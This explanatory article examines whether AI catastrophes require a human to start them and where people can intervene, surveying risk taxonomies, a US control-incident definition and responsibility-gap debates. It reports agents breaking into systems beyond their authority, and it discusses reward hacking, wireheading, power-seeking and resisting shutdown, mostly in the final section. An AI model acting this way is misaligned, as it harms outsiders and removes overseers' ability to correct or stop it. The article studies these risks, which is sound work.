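# Human initiation and human intervention in AI catastrophes

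## What it means for a person to start or stop an AI catastrophe

An AI catastrophe is harm on the scale of a society or larger that an AI system causes or helps to cause. None has happened yet. Researchers, companies and governments disagree about whether one could begin without a person starting it, and about how far people could stop it once it had begun. Some of this disagreement is about facts, but some arises because "a human started it" can mean that somebody built the system, told it to do the damage, wanted the damage, or approved the damaging act at the last moment.

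If AI can do great harm only when somebody wants it to, then prevention mostly means keeping powerful systems away from dangerous people by checking who the customers are, refusing harmful requests and prosecuting offenders. These measures don't help when a system does damage that nobody intended. Researchers therefore commonly distinguish misuse (harm that a person intends) from accident (harm that nobody intends) and from structural risk, which arises from the incentives and interactions of many actors.

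A person's role in a catastrophe also matters for blame and law. Criminal courts usually ask what the accused intended or knowingly risked, while a civil court may hold a company liable for a careless design even if nobody meant harm. An opinion column, NDTV Profit's *The Next Big Crisis Will Be Caused By An AI Agent*, contrasts AI with the 2008 financial crisis, when bankers sold products they did not fully understand but were at least people who could in principle be held to account. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a body of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly established in 2025, warned in its preliminary report that AI systems that act in the world can cause loss and harm "without an identifiable human in the loop". It concluded that liability rules must take account of who had operational control.

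### Basic terms

Catastrophe has no agreed threshold. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) defines it as affecting roughly 10% of the world's population over a wide area, with eventual recovery still possible. That would be more than 800 million people today, and at least one of the paper's own examples could fall short, since a cyberattack that crippled one nation's financial system could affect that many people only in India or China. Harm on the scale of a society is a looser and more practical test. Extinction, the death of every human being, is the extreme case and needs its own name because recovery is impossible. Grey and Segerie class it as an existential risk, a category that also includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose their power to shape events.

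The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI defines an AI agent as "a computer system that can plan and autonomously act towards achieving goals". An agent uses whatever tools it has, which may include a web browser, an email account or the ability to run code. Unlike a chatbot, which answers and then waits for the next question, an agent keeps working. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Turkish news agency Anadolu for its article *As AI agents act in unexpected ways, is ‘rogue AI’ really here?* that the user can take a shower or go to sleep in the meantime.

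In an evaluation, developers or outside examiners give an AI system tasks to learn what it can do and how it behaves. They often run these tests in a sandbox, an isolated computer that the system should not be able to reach beyond.

The phrase "loss of control" is used in many ways. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a press release of 21 September from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, defines it as a situation in which people cannot "reliably direct, constrain or stop" an AI system that acts autonomously. Because of the word "reliably", an operator who stops a misbehaving agent once has not thereby shown control. The operator would also have to be able to count on stopping the next one, or a more capable one. The definition does not mention what the system was trying to do or how much damage it did.

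Loss of control and catastrophe are separate. An agent that nobody can switch off might only fill a disk with useless files, while a government might order an AI system to carry out a massacre and keep full control of it throughout.

### Four senses of starting an event

An *enabling decision* is a person's choice to build, deploy, connect or test a system, where the harm could not have happened without that choice. A *harmful instruction* is a person's order to take the action that causes the harm. *Harmful intent* is a person's wish for the harm to occur. *Final authorisation* is a person's approval of the specific harmful act just before it happens.

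In a hypothetical case, a hospital group connects an AI agent to its purchasing system and tells it to cut supply costs by a tenth before the end of the quarter. The medical oxygen contract is among the group's largest, and the group can cancel it with a day's notice. On a Friday evening, the agent gives notice and invites bids from cheaper suppliers. Nobody reads the message. By Sunday the oxygen tank is low, and patients on ventilators begin to die.

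The engineers who built the agent, the managers who bought it, and the administrator who let it end contracts without a signature all made enabling decisions, but nobody gave a harmful instruction. The hospital told the agent to save money, and cancelling the oxygen was one of many ways to do that. The order was careless because it did not list the supplies that the agent must leave alone, but a careless order is not an order to do the harmful act. If it were, nearly every order would count as harmful, because almost any goal can be reached by some harmful route. Nobody intended harm either, and nobody gave final authorisation, which the purchasing system did not require.

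Small changes to the story change the answers.

| What happened | Enabling decision | Harmful instruction | Harmful intent | Final authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent has a savings target and cancels the oxygen unprompted | Yes | No | No | No |
| A manager, wrongly believing that a second supplier is in place, tells the agent to end the oxygen contract next month; it does so without checking back | Yes | Yes | No | No |
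| The agent proposes 200 changes, the oxygen among them, and a clerk approves the whole list unread | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| An employee who wants patients to die, and who has seen in a trial run what the agent will do, sets the same savings target | Yes | No | Yes | No |

The clerk's case is hard to classify because she formally approved the cancellation, and her employer might have to answer for it, but she made no judgement about oxygen. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says that having a human reviewer, whether at the end of a workflow or at every step, does not automatically improve the outcome. The murderous employee poses a different problem, because anyone who searched the agent's records for a harmful instruction would find only a request to save money.

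This case involves one hospital rather than a whole society. If several hundred hospitals had bought the same agent and set the same target, the result would be closer to a catastrophe, but the answers in the table would stay the same. More people would have shared in the enabling decisions, and each person's share would have been smaller.

Anadolu reported a similar but milder case, in which an Australian man asked an AI agent to get him into a full Pilates class. The agent broke into the gym's booking system and cancelled another customer's place. The man had made an enabling decision, but according to the report he neither ordered the break-in nor wished the other customer harm.

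The claim that every AI catastrophe begins with a human decision is trivially true if it means an enabling decision, because somebody chose to build every AI system. Even a system designed by other AI systems traces back to human builders. But people also chose to build every bridge that collapses and every ship that sinks, so the claim does not help distinguish likely catastrophes from unlikely ones. In the other senses, the claim is substantive, and means that a catastrophe requires somebody to order the harmful act, to want the harm, or to approve the act beforehand, depending on the sense. Each of these versions could be false, and a single real counterexample would refute it.

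Even if it is trivially true that human decisions enable AI catastrophes, identifying those decisions is useful because someone might have chosen differently. A business can start looking for them with the questions in Mondaq's *AI Agents*, a guide for company lawyers and executives: who owns the system, who approves its deployment, who monitors the risks, and who decides whether a use is acceptable. According to the guide, many firms have not settled the answers.

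Public statements about AI risk usually concern one of the four senses without naming it. A discussion paper for Britain's AI Safety Summit of 2023, quoted in Rappler's *AI seeking to ‘reduce human control’ among risks tackled*, warned that AI systems might steer society against its long-term interests "even without any intention by any AI developer". This excludes harmful intent, but only by developers. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, said in Reuters' *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report* that science cannot guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm, "either on its own or due to malicious users". He too is distinguishing harm that somebody wants from harm that nobody wants, since people still built the system that acts "on its own". The summary of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI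 Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* is about instructions. It states of the Hugging Face incident of 2026, in which agents under test at OpenAI broke into another company's systems: "No human directed the individual steps." OpenAI had still made the enabling decision to run the test.

The opposite mistake is to conclude that the machine must have wanted the harm because no person did. Headlines about "rogue" agents encourage this. Glyn Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, calls the word an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures important issues, though he takes the incidents seriously. The oxygen case can happen without malice from a person or a machine, if the system has a target and the power to cancel, and the office is empty on a Friday night.

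### Where people can intervene

Intervention is human action that prevents, detects, halts or contains a harmful course of events. People can intervene before deployment, during the event, or afterwards, when they can still limit the damage and begin to recover.

Before deployment, people can remove one of the conditions that the harm depends on. Bengio, in the release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, names three conditions for loss of control: a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what people intended), the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* describes two strands of safety research that address the goal and the environment. Alignment work tries to make the system reliably pursue what its developers intend, while work on external control and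 security limits what the system can do. The hospital could have bought an agent trained to ask before touching critical supplies. It could also have denied the agent the power to end contracts, which would have protected the patients however the agent was trained.

Testing belongs to this stage, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI argues that testers must examine the whole deployed system, including its tools, environment and users, not just the model. A purchasing agent that can only recommend poses a different risk from the same agent with authority to act. Testing can also cause harm. The Hugging Face break-in came out of training and evaluation, so the safe time to intervene is before a system is connected to anything it could damage, which may be well before its release.

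During the event, somebody has to notice the problem and have both the authority to act and a means that works in the time left. NDTV Profit distinguishes having the authority to intervene from being able to exercise it. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion article on military systems, turns this into a test under which accountable people must be able to "prevent, interrupt or contain" consequential actions outside the system's authorised scope, within the time that the mission requires. In its hypothetical example, an operator suspends a logistics system's authority to redirect shipments and the screen confirms the order, but a second agent, to which the first had delegated part of the work, keeps issuing changes through another service. The test doesn't require proof that any machine meant to disobey. It also makes control depend on a deadline, which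 the UN panel's definition does not do explicitly, and that deadline may be decisive in a fast-moving emergency.

Stopping the system may not stop the harm. Suppose that a hospital manager discovers the cancelled contract on Saturday and shuts the agent down at once. The supplier already has the cancellation notice and will not deliver the oxygen. Hindustan Times reports that the Reserve Bank of India has proposed that the firms it regulates should be able to override, suspend or deactivate their models, if necessary with a kill switch. A kill switch would have stopped the hospital's agent, but it would not have restored the delivery. To do that, the manager has to telephone the supplier. This is containment, which means acting on the consequences after the system has stopped.

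Two of the ways to start an event, making an enabling decision and giving final authorisation, are also chances to prevent it, because the person responsible can refuse. The clerk with the list of 200 changes was formally the person who approved the deaths, and was also the hospital's last safeguard against them.

Recovery comes afterwards and includes moving patients, restoring the contract, and finding out what went wrong. How well it goes depends on resilience, the capacity of people and institutions to survive a harm and recover from it. Resilience reduces the harm that a given course of events does, whereas intervention changes the course itself. If a nurse spots the falling gauge and has the contract reinstated before the tank runs dry, she has intervened. If nobody notices the problem but the basement holds a week's reserve of cylinders, the patients live because the hospital was resilient.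 The reserve has to be there beforehand, so resilience needs to be built well before it is used.

Each also supports the other. Eurasia Review says operators should be able to carry on essential functions without the AI when they can no longer justify its permissions. A hospital that has dismissed its purchasing department will hesitate to switch off its AI agent, perhaps for too long, while one whose staff still know how to buy supplies themselves can switch it off on mere suspicion.

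Grey and Segerie point out that humanity could not learn from a mistake that caused its extinction and build better safeguards afterwards. Resilience could help only by keeping enough people alive to make the event a catastrophe rather than an extinction.

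## How researchers and governments classify the causes

Most classifications of AI risk begin by separating misuse from accidents. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) called this a prevailing approach in the field. They count any unethical use of AI as misuse, with malicious use only the clearest case, and attribute accidents to systems that behave in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road. People who work on preventing accidents try to build systems that engineers can inspect and that can handle unfamiliar situations.

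These two definitions leave a gap, because misuse depends on how a person behaves and accident on how a machine behaves. A technology can work as designed, be used by people who mean no harm, and still make a disaster more likely. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the example of the European railway system before the First World War, whose interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise their armies quickly and completely or not at all. According to one prominent interpretation, which historians still debate, this helped cause a war that grew largely out of defensive decisions.

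Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore added a structural perspective, which looks at how incentives and surroundings shape people's decisions. AI can change those surroundings. If it let one nuclear power track another's hidden missiles and submarines, the threatened country might fear losing its ability to retaliate and escalate first in a crisis. The resulting war might involve no AI. Existing pressures also affect how people build AI. Investigators found that an Uber self-driving car that killed someone in early 2018 had detected the victim in time to brake, although commentators had blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that it would be oversensitive and make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit.

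The misuse and accident perspectives both focus on a single person, a malicious user or a careless engineer, whose different behaviour would have made the harm much less likely. Under the structural perspective, the risk in many situations would stay about the same if one person behaved differently, because someone else would face the same pressure. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set the snow moving.

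The three labels can overlap. The Uber crash, for example, was an accident that also had structural causes. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, an online primer, accepts this overlap. It says the term "structural risk" could be reserved for risks in which structural causes are especially important, but warns that such a category would have vague boundaries. Other work, such as Kilian (2024), *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, treats structural risk as a subject of its own.

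### The dispute over the word "accident"

Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, objects that neither word describes the most likely route to an existential disaster ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). "Accident" suggests that nobody could have foreseen the disaster, which excuses developers who should have foreseen it and in some cases did. "Misuse" suggests that someone set out to destroy the world, which almost nobody wants to do. He expects disaster to come from somewhat selfish people who accept some risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves, with no regulation to make them bear the consequences. He compares this to climate change.

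Several researchers disagreed in the comments under the post. Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought the word "structural", rather than "accident", suggested that nobody in particular had done wrong. Krueger called this a good point, but worried that blaming developers would lead people to think that more care was the whole solution, when incentives push developers to take less care.

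Steven Byrnes defended the distinction because newcomers often miss it. He wrote that when they hear AI might kill everyone, they tend to assume someone will use it for that purpose, however often he explains that he means something else. He wanted a way to separate cases where the people who turned the system on wanted everyone dead from cases where they didn't. Rob Bensinger made nearly the same distinction, based on what the developers intended. If someone builds an AI to make himself dictator and then cannot control it, Bensinger counts the result as an accident, because the man's wishes had no influence on the outcome.

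Krueger asked whether "intended" meant that the developers had sought the result or only that they could have predicted it. The difference matters when a company releases a product that it knows may do great damage. Krueger held that "a known side-effect is not an accident," whereas Byrnes would call the damage an accident however reckless the company had been.

Much of this disagreement is about what a word implies, and both men agreed that the two categories do not cover everything. In an example from Byrnes that fits neither, two countries at war each use an AI system to help them win, both systems do what their makers wanted, and the fighting wipes out humanity. Byrnes and Bensinger's distinction is the useful one for deciding whether an AI catastrophe needs someone who wants it, because it isolates harmful intent. It is a poor guide to prevention because the unintended category includes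 both developers who could not have known the danger and developers who knew it and took the risk.

### Critch and Russell's decision tree

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, tried to build a classification that left nothing out. They borrowed the fault tree from safety engineering, in which engineers start from the failure they want to avoid and divide its possible causes until every case has a place. Completeness alone was not enough for them. One could sort every risk by whether the day of the month is a prime number, they noted, and learn nothing. They chose to sort by accountability, which meant asking whose actions led to the harm, whether those people acted as one, and whether they acted deliberately. The tree starts from the condition that AI has caused harm to a whole society, and its branches amount to five questions:

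1. Was one institution mainly responsible for creating the technology? If not, the harm is Type 1, diffusion of responsibility.
2. Did the creators expect it to affect society on a large scale? If not, the harm is Type 2, "bigger than expected". A chatbot that gives personal advice might do well in a small trial, then spread to half of all young adults and persuade whole groups of friends to leave their jobs.
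3. Did the creators expect the effect to be harmful? If they expected it to be good, the harm is Type 3, "worse than expected".
4. Did they want the harm? If they merely put up with it for the sake of profit or some other goal, it is Type 4, wilful indifference.
5. Who wanted it? Type 5 is weaponization by criminals, and Type 6 is weaponization by states.

Only Types 5 and 6 involve harmful intent. Type 4 is a separate category for knowingly taking a risk, which Krueger thought the word "accident" concealed. Type 1 covers much of what Zwetsloot and Dafoe call structural risk, and Critch and Russell cite them for it.

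A story called the Production Web illustrates Type 1. Competing software companies sell assistants that recommend profitable decisions to managers. The assistants work so well that managers let them run the staff directly, and firms that keep people in charge fall behind on price and speed. In time, automated companies in mining, construction, freight and manufacturing trade mainly with one another and need nothing from anyone outside. For years most people live better. But the companies pursue a mixture of profit, size and market share that their software learned by imitating human executives, and nothing in that mixture protects human life once the companies no longer depend on people. They use up farmland, drinking water and even oxygen. By the time everyone agrees this is happening, people rely on the companies for their basic needs and cannot easily stop them. At best, humanity shuts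 them down and endures decades of hardship, possibly including famine; at worst, it becomes extinct.

In The Corrupt Mediator, a story about Type 3, a single company sells software that helps governments negotiate laws and treaties. The company trains the software to increase how much governments use it, assuming that heavy use means good service. The software learns to settle small disputes in ways that please the officials involved, while the agreements between their governments grow more complicated. Soon the governments cannot conduct foreign affairs without it. Trade declines over many years, and wars become more frequent. Nobody at the company wanted this or told the software to do it. The governments presumably signed each agreement, but they did not approve a war in any of them.

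Critch and Russell offer both fictional stories as illustrations, not forecasts. The stories show that these types are coherent, but not that they are likely. The tree also classifies harm by customers less well than harm by creators. Critch and Russell say that Types 2 to 6 depend on the intentions of the technology's creators, yet their discussion of Type 5 is about criminals who obtain and alter other people's technology. A hospital employee who uses a harmless company's purchasing agent to kill patients fits the idea of Type 5, but the tree's questions about the creators would place the case in a different type.

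### What the MIT repository counts

*The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), a project led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), collected existing classifications of AI risks. The team drew 1,725 risks from 74 documents and coded 1,480 of them by cause. For each of these, coders gave exactly one answer to each of three questions: who or what caused the risk, whether it was intentional, and whether it arose before or after the system's deployment.

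| Question | Shares of the coded risks |
|---|---|
| Who or what caused it? | AI 42%, human 38%, other 21% |
| Was it intentional? | Intentional 35%, unintentional 35%, other about 30% |
| When did it arise? | Before deployment 13%, after deployment 62%, other 25% |

"Other" covers risks whose source document was unclear, risks that arise from people and AI together, and risks that span both periods. "Intentional" applies to any expected outcome of pursuing a goal, including a machine's goal. Read literally, it includes side effects that somebody foresaw but did not want. On that reading, the answer to Krueger's question is that foresight is enough for intent, and a risk can be coded "intentional" even if no person wished for harm.

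In the previous section's hospital example, the agent cancelled the oxygen contract to save money, so a coder would probably classify the cause as AI, unintentional and post-deployment. That code would omit the managers who gave the agent the power to cancel contracts. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme simplifies matters and that many risks come from people and AI together, but they suggest that regulators might address risks caused by people through training requirements and those caused by AI through technical standards. In the hospital's case, requiring a person to sign every cancellation would probably do more good than a technical standard.

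These percentages reflect what authors chose to write about, not how often the risks occur. A report that lists ten kinds of fraud can add ten entries, even if nobody ever commits any of them, while human extinction may be a single entry in another report. Slattery and colleagues did not record how likely or severe each risk was. They also did not have two people code every risk independently, and they have yet to test whether outsiders would assign the same codes. Risks from several AI systems interacting, the subject of the Production Web, appear in only 7% of the frameworks, but that figure does not measure how dangerous they are.

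Readers easily mistake such counts for findings about the world. ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks* reported that the repository attributed 51% of risks to AI and 34% to people, with 65% arising during deployment and 10% during development. It summed this up as "it's the machine's fault". The AI share has since fallen to 42%. Over the same period the collection grew from 43 documents to 74, as the version history in MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) and the later paper show, so the different set of documents could explain the drop without any change in how AI behaves.

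The MIT AI Risk Initiative also tracks reported incidents. An earlier edition of its *AI Incident Tracker* classed 51% of them as intentional and only 2% as arising before deployment. These figures are closer to evidence about what happens, but they depend on what people notice and report, and many of the incidents involve fraud and faked videos. None of the incidents was a catastrophe, so the 51% does not show how likely it is that a catastrophe would be deliberate.

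### The American definition of a control incident

Governments need categories to decide what organisations should report and investigate. In the summer of 2026, AI agents under test acted against outside targets without instruction. On 16 October, three United States agencies published guidance on such events: the National Security Agency (NSA), the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, contains ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision.

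The document uses the term "SI control incident". SI stands for "super intelligence", which a recent executive order directed federal agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The term does not mean that the systems surpass human ability.

According to NIST, NSA and CISA, a control incident occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies (explicit or implicit), controls or security measures an operator uses to limit the task or maintain human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it. A near-miss is an event that stopped short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

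A footnote gives two examples of actions that count as instructed. The first results from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides orders in material that the agent reads. The second comes from a model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that somebody built in deliberately. The visible damage might be the same as in a control incident, but investigators would look for an attacker. The agencies also separate control incidents from cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or its information is the target. In a control incident, the AI system is the source, and the harm may not involve hacking. An agent can cause one by moving machinery or spending money without authority.

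The definition does not require harm or proof of the agent's intent. An event can still qualify if it involves human error, since the agencies' examples include an agent that exploits a weakness a person left by mistake. *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, in National Law Review, reduces the test to whether the agent itself departed from its mandate.

The variations on the oxygen case show how much this test depends on instruction. The agent that cancels the contract unprompted acts without instruction but breaks no explicit rule. This is a control incident if the hospital had an implicit policy against endangering patients, as it surely did. If a manager mistakenly orders the cancellation, there is no control incident, even though nobody meant any harm. The employee who sets a savings target because he wants patients to die has not directed the agent to cancel anything, so the definition,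 read literally, could treat his murder of the patients as a control incident.

The definition leaves unclear whether approving an action that an agent proposes counts as directing the agent. If it does, an agent that hid a dangerous step in a long list and got a person to approve the list in a hurry would have acted on instructions.

The distinction may matter very little to an injured outsider. The opinion column *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) criticises the guidance for leaving victims exposed. A company whose systems have failed must respond whether the agent acted on its own or under an attacker's orders, and it may not know which for weeks. The definition is better suited to the organisation that ran the agent, which has the records and needs to know whether its controls failed.

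### The responsibility gap

Philosophers had asked who is responsible for such acts long before these agents existed. In *The Responsibility Gap*, Andreas Matthias (2004) argued that holding a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does, as is usual, is fair only if they can predict and control its behaviour. A machine that keeps learning after it is put into use may act in ways neither could have foreseen, and Matthias concluded that holding them responsible would then be unjust. The machine cannot be held responsible either, which leaves nobody responsible. He did not think society would realistically give up such machines.

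In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to war. He imagined an autonomous weapon that commits what would ordinarily be a war crime, and considered blaming its programmers, the officer who sent it into battle, and the weapon itself. Neither the programmers nor the officer chose the target, and the more autonomous the weapon is, the less its act follows from the officer's order. Punishing a machine makes no sense if it cannot suffer. Sparrow held that a just war requires someone we can fairly hold responsible for each death, and concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

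Critics reply that the people who deploy a system are responsible for the risk they took, even if they could not predict the particular act. Byrnes gave a relevant example while arguing with Krueger about the word "accident". A driver who shuts his eyes for 20 seconds on a dare and crashes through the front door of a shop is plainly to blame, even though he could not have said which door he would hit. Krueger disagreed with Byrnes about the word, but he also holds developers responsible when they fail to predict exactly what would go wrong. Some liability rules go further and require no fault at all.

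Sparrow had considered a version of this reply. Armies already accept that some shells go astray, and they hold the officer who orders the bombardment responsible. He thought the comparison failed if the weapon truly chose its own targets. But the officer still chose to release a weapon he could not predict, and that choice can itself be reckless. The reply therefore seems strong where one organisation deploys a system it knows to be unpredictable, as a company does when it tests a powerful agent.

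The case for blaming any one firm is much weaker in the Production Web scenario. Thousands of firms automated a little at a time, and any firm that refused would have gone out of business without changing the result. Critch and Russell conclude that there may be no single party mainly to blame for harm of this kind. This gap in responsibility comes from the number of people involved, not from the unpredictability of a machine, and holding each deployer answerable for its own share might leave most of the harm unaccounted for.

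Who is answerable for an event is also separate from how it began. The table below shows how each scheme treats the four senses in which a person might have started the harm.

| Scheme | Enabling decision | Harmful instruction | Harmful intent | Final authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse and accident | Present in both | Common in misuse but not essential | Separates the clearest cases | Not considered |
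| Structural risk (Zwetsloot and Dafoe) | Central: asks what pressures shaped it | Not needed | Not needed | Not considered |
| Decision tree (Critch and Russell) | Asks whether one institution was mainly responsible | Not considered | Present only in Types 5 and 6 | Not considered |
| MIT repository (Slattery and colleagues) | May be coded "human", or lost if the code is "AI" | No separate code | Merged with foresight and with the goals of machines | No separate code |
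| Control incident (NIST, NSA and CISA) | Assumed, and may include an error | Rules the event out | Not considered | Unclear whether approval counts as direction |
| Responsibility gap (Matthias, Sparrow) | In dispute: is it enough for blame? | Absent for the specific act | Absent | Absent |

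## Arguments that no person need intend or order the harm

Four arguments explain how AI could do great harm that nobody wanted or ordered, even though somebody made a decision that enabled it. They concern badly specified goals, the usefulness of power for almost any goal, fast reactions between automated systems, and competition that pushes people to hand over decisions to AI.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that each step of such an argument needs its own evidence. Showing that a system can do serious harm does not show that the harm would spread, that people would fail to stop it, or that they could not recover. An argument for extinction needs more steps, because people live in so many places and circumstances that some might survive the collapse of whole societies. Researchers at RAND have studied extinction separately.

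### Wrongly specified goals and reward hacking

Developers train many AI systems by rewarding good results, and the reward has to be something that a computer can score. What people actually want is usually harder to score, so developers use a stand-in. The argument has four premises:

1. Somebody gives a system a measurable target in place of the real aim.
2. In some situations the two come apart, so that a system can do well on the target while failing at the aim.
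3. The system is capable enough to find such a situation.
4. It has enough power to do serious damage there before anyone corrects the target.

Reward hacking means scoring well in a way the designers did not intend. A school does something similar if it raises its average mark by encouraging weak pupils to stay home on exam day.

In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, Bengio compares the problem to how companies behave. Society wants companies to supply useful things without doing harm, but the instruction it gives them is closer to "maximise profit within the law". Companies find loopholes. Some pollute and pay the fine because it is less than the profit they make by polluting, and some lobby to change the law. Bengio expects more powerful companies to find more loopholes, and he expects the same of AI. In his most extreme example, people ask an AI to fix climate change and it designs a virus that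 kills much of the population, because the instructions did not make clear what counted as harm.

He also describes wireheading, in which a system gains control of its own reward. The name comes from experiments in which an animal could press a lever to stimulate the pleasure centres of its brain, and kept pressing until it starved. An AI system that controlled its own reward might treat the task people gave it as secondary to maintaining that reward.

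The first three premises describe things that already happen, including among agents tested in 2026. The fourth is uncertain, because cheating on a test is very different from damaging a society. The climate example also seems to assume a system that can design a deadly virus but cannot recognize that nobody wanted one. The argument does not need this assumption, since a system might correctly represent what people meant and still pursue the target because training rewarded hitting it.

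### Instrumental subgoals

A subgoal is instrumental if it helps with some other goal. Money, computing power, information and staying switched on help with almost any task. If a system plans by predicting the consequences of its actions, and its picture of the world is accurate enough to include these facts, its plans may come to include acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown without anyone telling it to do either. This is dangerous when its goal also differs from what people intended, because it may then keep its resources from people trying to correct it.

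Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, illustrates the difference that power makes with an imagined AI system that runs an electrical grid. Because of a flaw in its goal, the system supplies only one of two towns during certain storms. This could do great harm, but the operators can fix it. It is much worse if the system breaks into other computers to improve its calculations, or resists when the operators try to remove it. Carlsmith contrasts such a system with a melted-down nuclear plant, which is hard to clean up but does not work against the people cleaning it.

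His example from a real system is a game of hide-and-seek that OpenAI ran in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. OpenAI rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them. The hiders learned to block the entrances to their room, and the seekers learned to get in with a ramp. The hiders then learned to take the ramp first and lock it inside the room. Controlling the blocks and ramps had become useful to both teams, though OpenAI didn't directly reward either team for it.

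Carlsmith cautions that the world was very simple, that it is unclear how much the systems planned, and that nobody was trying to discourage them from taking things. He treats the general hypothesis, known as instrumental convergence, as an empirical claim that could be false. Training might produce a grid controller that plans cleverly for its one favoured town but never considers seizing power, especially since developers will penalise any power-seeking they see. He doubts that this would be easy, because the system would have to keep passing over plans that would be useful according to its own model of the world.

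Critics add that people also plan, and many have little interest in power. Carlsmith agrees that power-seeking depends on an agent's goals, abilities and circumstances together. Some researchers have tried to support the argument with mathematical theorems, but Thorstad disputes how much these theorems establish in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*.

### Fast interaction among systems that are harmless alone

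The next argument does not require any system to have a faulty goal or a tendency to seek power. Suppose two suppliers of medical oxygen let software set their prices. One program charges 1% less than its rival, and the other charges 5% more because its owner delivers faster. Each rule is reasonable, and each program would pass a test on its own. Together they multiply the price by 0.99 × 1.05, or about 1.04, in every round, so it doubles every 18 rounds. If the programs update once a week, the doubling takes four months and somebody will notice, but it takes only 18 seconds if they update every second.

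The harm depends on a loop in which each system reacts to the others and makes their next reaction larger. The loop also has to run too fast for people to break it, and to involve something that society needs. Automated trading has come close to this, as in the Flash Crash of 2010. Sienicki and Sienicki point to the related danger that essential institutions may fail at the same time if they rely on the same models or infrastructure. This could happen if several hundred hospitals bought the same AI purchasing agent.

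But a runaway price is also easy to reverse, because someone can halt the programs and set a sensible price. To cause a catastrophe, the loop would have to do physical damage that a halt could not undo, or run through services that people could not halt without serious harm.

### Gradual transfer of decisions under competition

People might also give up control one decision at a time. An AI system makes some decision faster or more cheaply than a person, so the organisation that hands the decision over gains an advantage. Its competitors follow, including those that would rather not. Over the years, people lose the skills and institutions they would need to take the decisions back. If the systems then serve human needs badly, nobody can correct them. Paul Christiano described a version of this in 2019, and Kulveit and colleagues' 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment* gave it its usual name.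 Critch and Russell's Production Web is a story about the same process.

The argument rests mainly on competition. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay that calls for limits on AI development, predicts that participants will cede control "not because those participants want to, but because they cannot afford not to". It predicts that, in practice, participants will cede some control this way and systems will take some power for themselves.

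Sienicki and Sienicki argue that delegating decisions does not by itself disempower people, who may keep the right to overrule the system, the means to replace it, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. On their account, disempowerment is permanent only when people have lost every realistic way to reverse it, which could happen without any disaster and even while living standards rise.

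A board of directors may discuss and approve each handover properly without anyone approving them as a whole. People also tend to check decisions less carefully as approval becomes habitual. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) describes a "zone of indifference" in which people accept decisions without further scrutiny, and treats it as a particular danger where agents pass work along a chain of other agents.

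### Bengio's routes with and without a malicious person

Bengio tries to state the conditions for disaster precisely. He defines a *potentially rogue AI* as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humanity. A system is *autonomous and goal-directed* if it sets and pursues its own goals, which may be steps towards goals that people gave it. He then puts forward two hypotheses:

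- Human-level intelligence is possible in a machine, because the brain is a biological machine.
- A computer that could learn as well as a person would generally surpass people, because it could copy itself, pool what the copies learned, and read far more than anyone can.

He draws three claims from these. People could build an autonomous, goal-directed system that is smarter than humans in every area. Such a system would be potentially rogue unless its goals guaranteed that it would not harm humanity. So people could build a potentially rogue AI as soon as they knew the principles of superintelligence.

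Each claim is about what could happen. Bengio accepts that a possible disaster may never occur, and then considers how one might. The simplest and fastest way is for a person who wants to kill a large part of humanity, and has the skill to build such a system, to give it that goal. Hatred and psychosis already lead some people to want this, but they rarely have the means. A public recipe and cheap hardware would give them the means. In this case, a person both intends the harm and orders it.

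His other routes need neither. Companies and armies may give systems more autonomy because it makes them more effective, and a harmful subgoal may follow. Wireheading may turn a harmless goal into a fixation on reward. Competition may also act like natural selection. As thousands of developers make small changes and keep the versions that perform best, they may favour greater autonomy without anyone deciding that machines should have it. In an intermediate example, an army intends some harm when it tells an AI system to destroy the enemy's computers, but it does not intend the system to treat the enemy's population as an obstacle.

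When Bengio wrote, language models had, in his words, "little or no agency". Agents have since become ordinary products, which removes one reason to think his argument remote. His second claim still sets a very demanding standard, because it counts any superintelligent system without a guarantee of safety as potentially rogue. It therefore cannot show how likely such a system would be to do harm.

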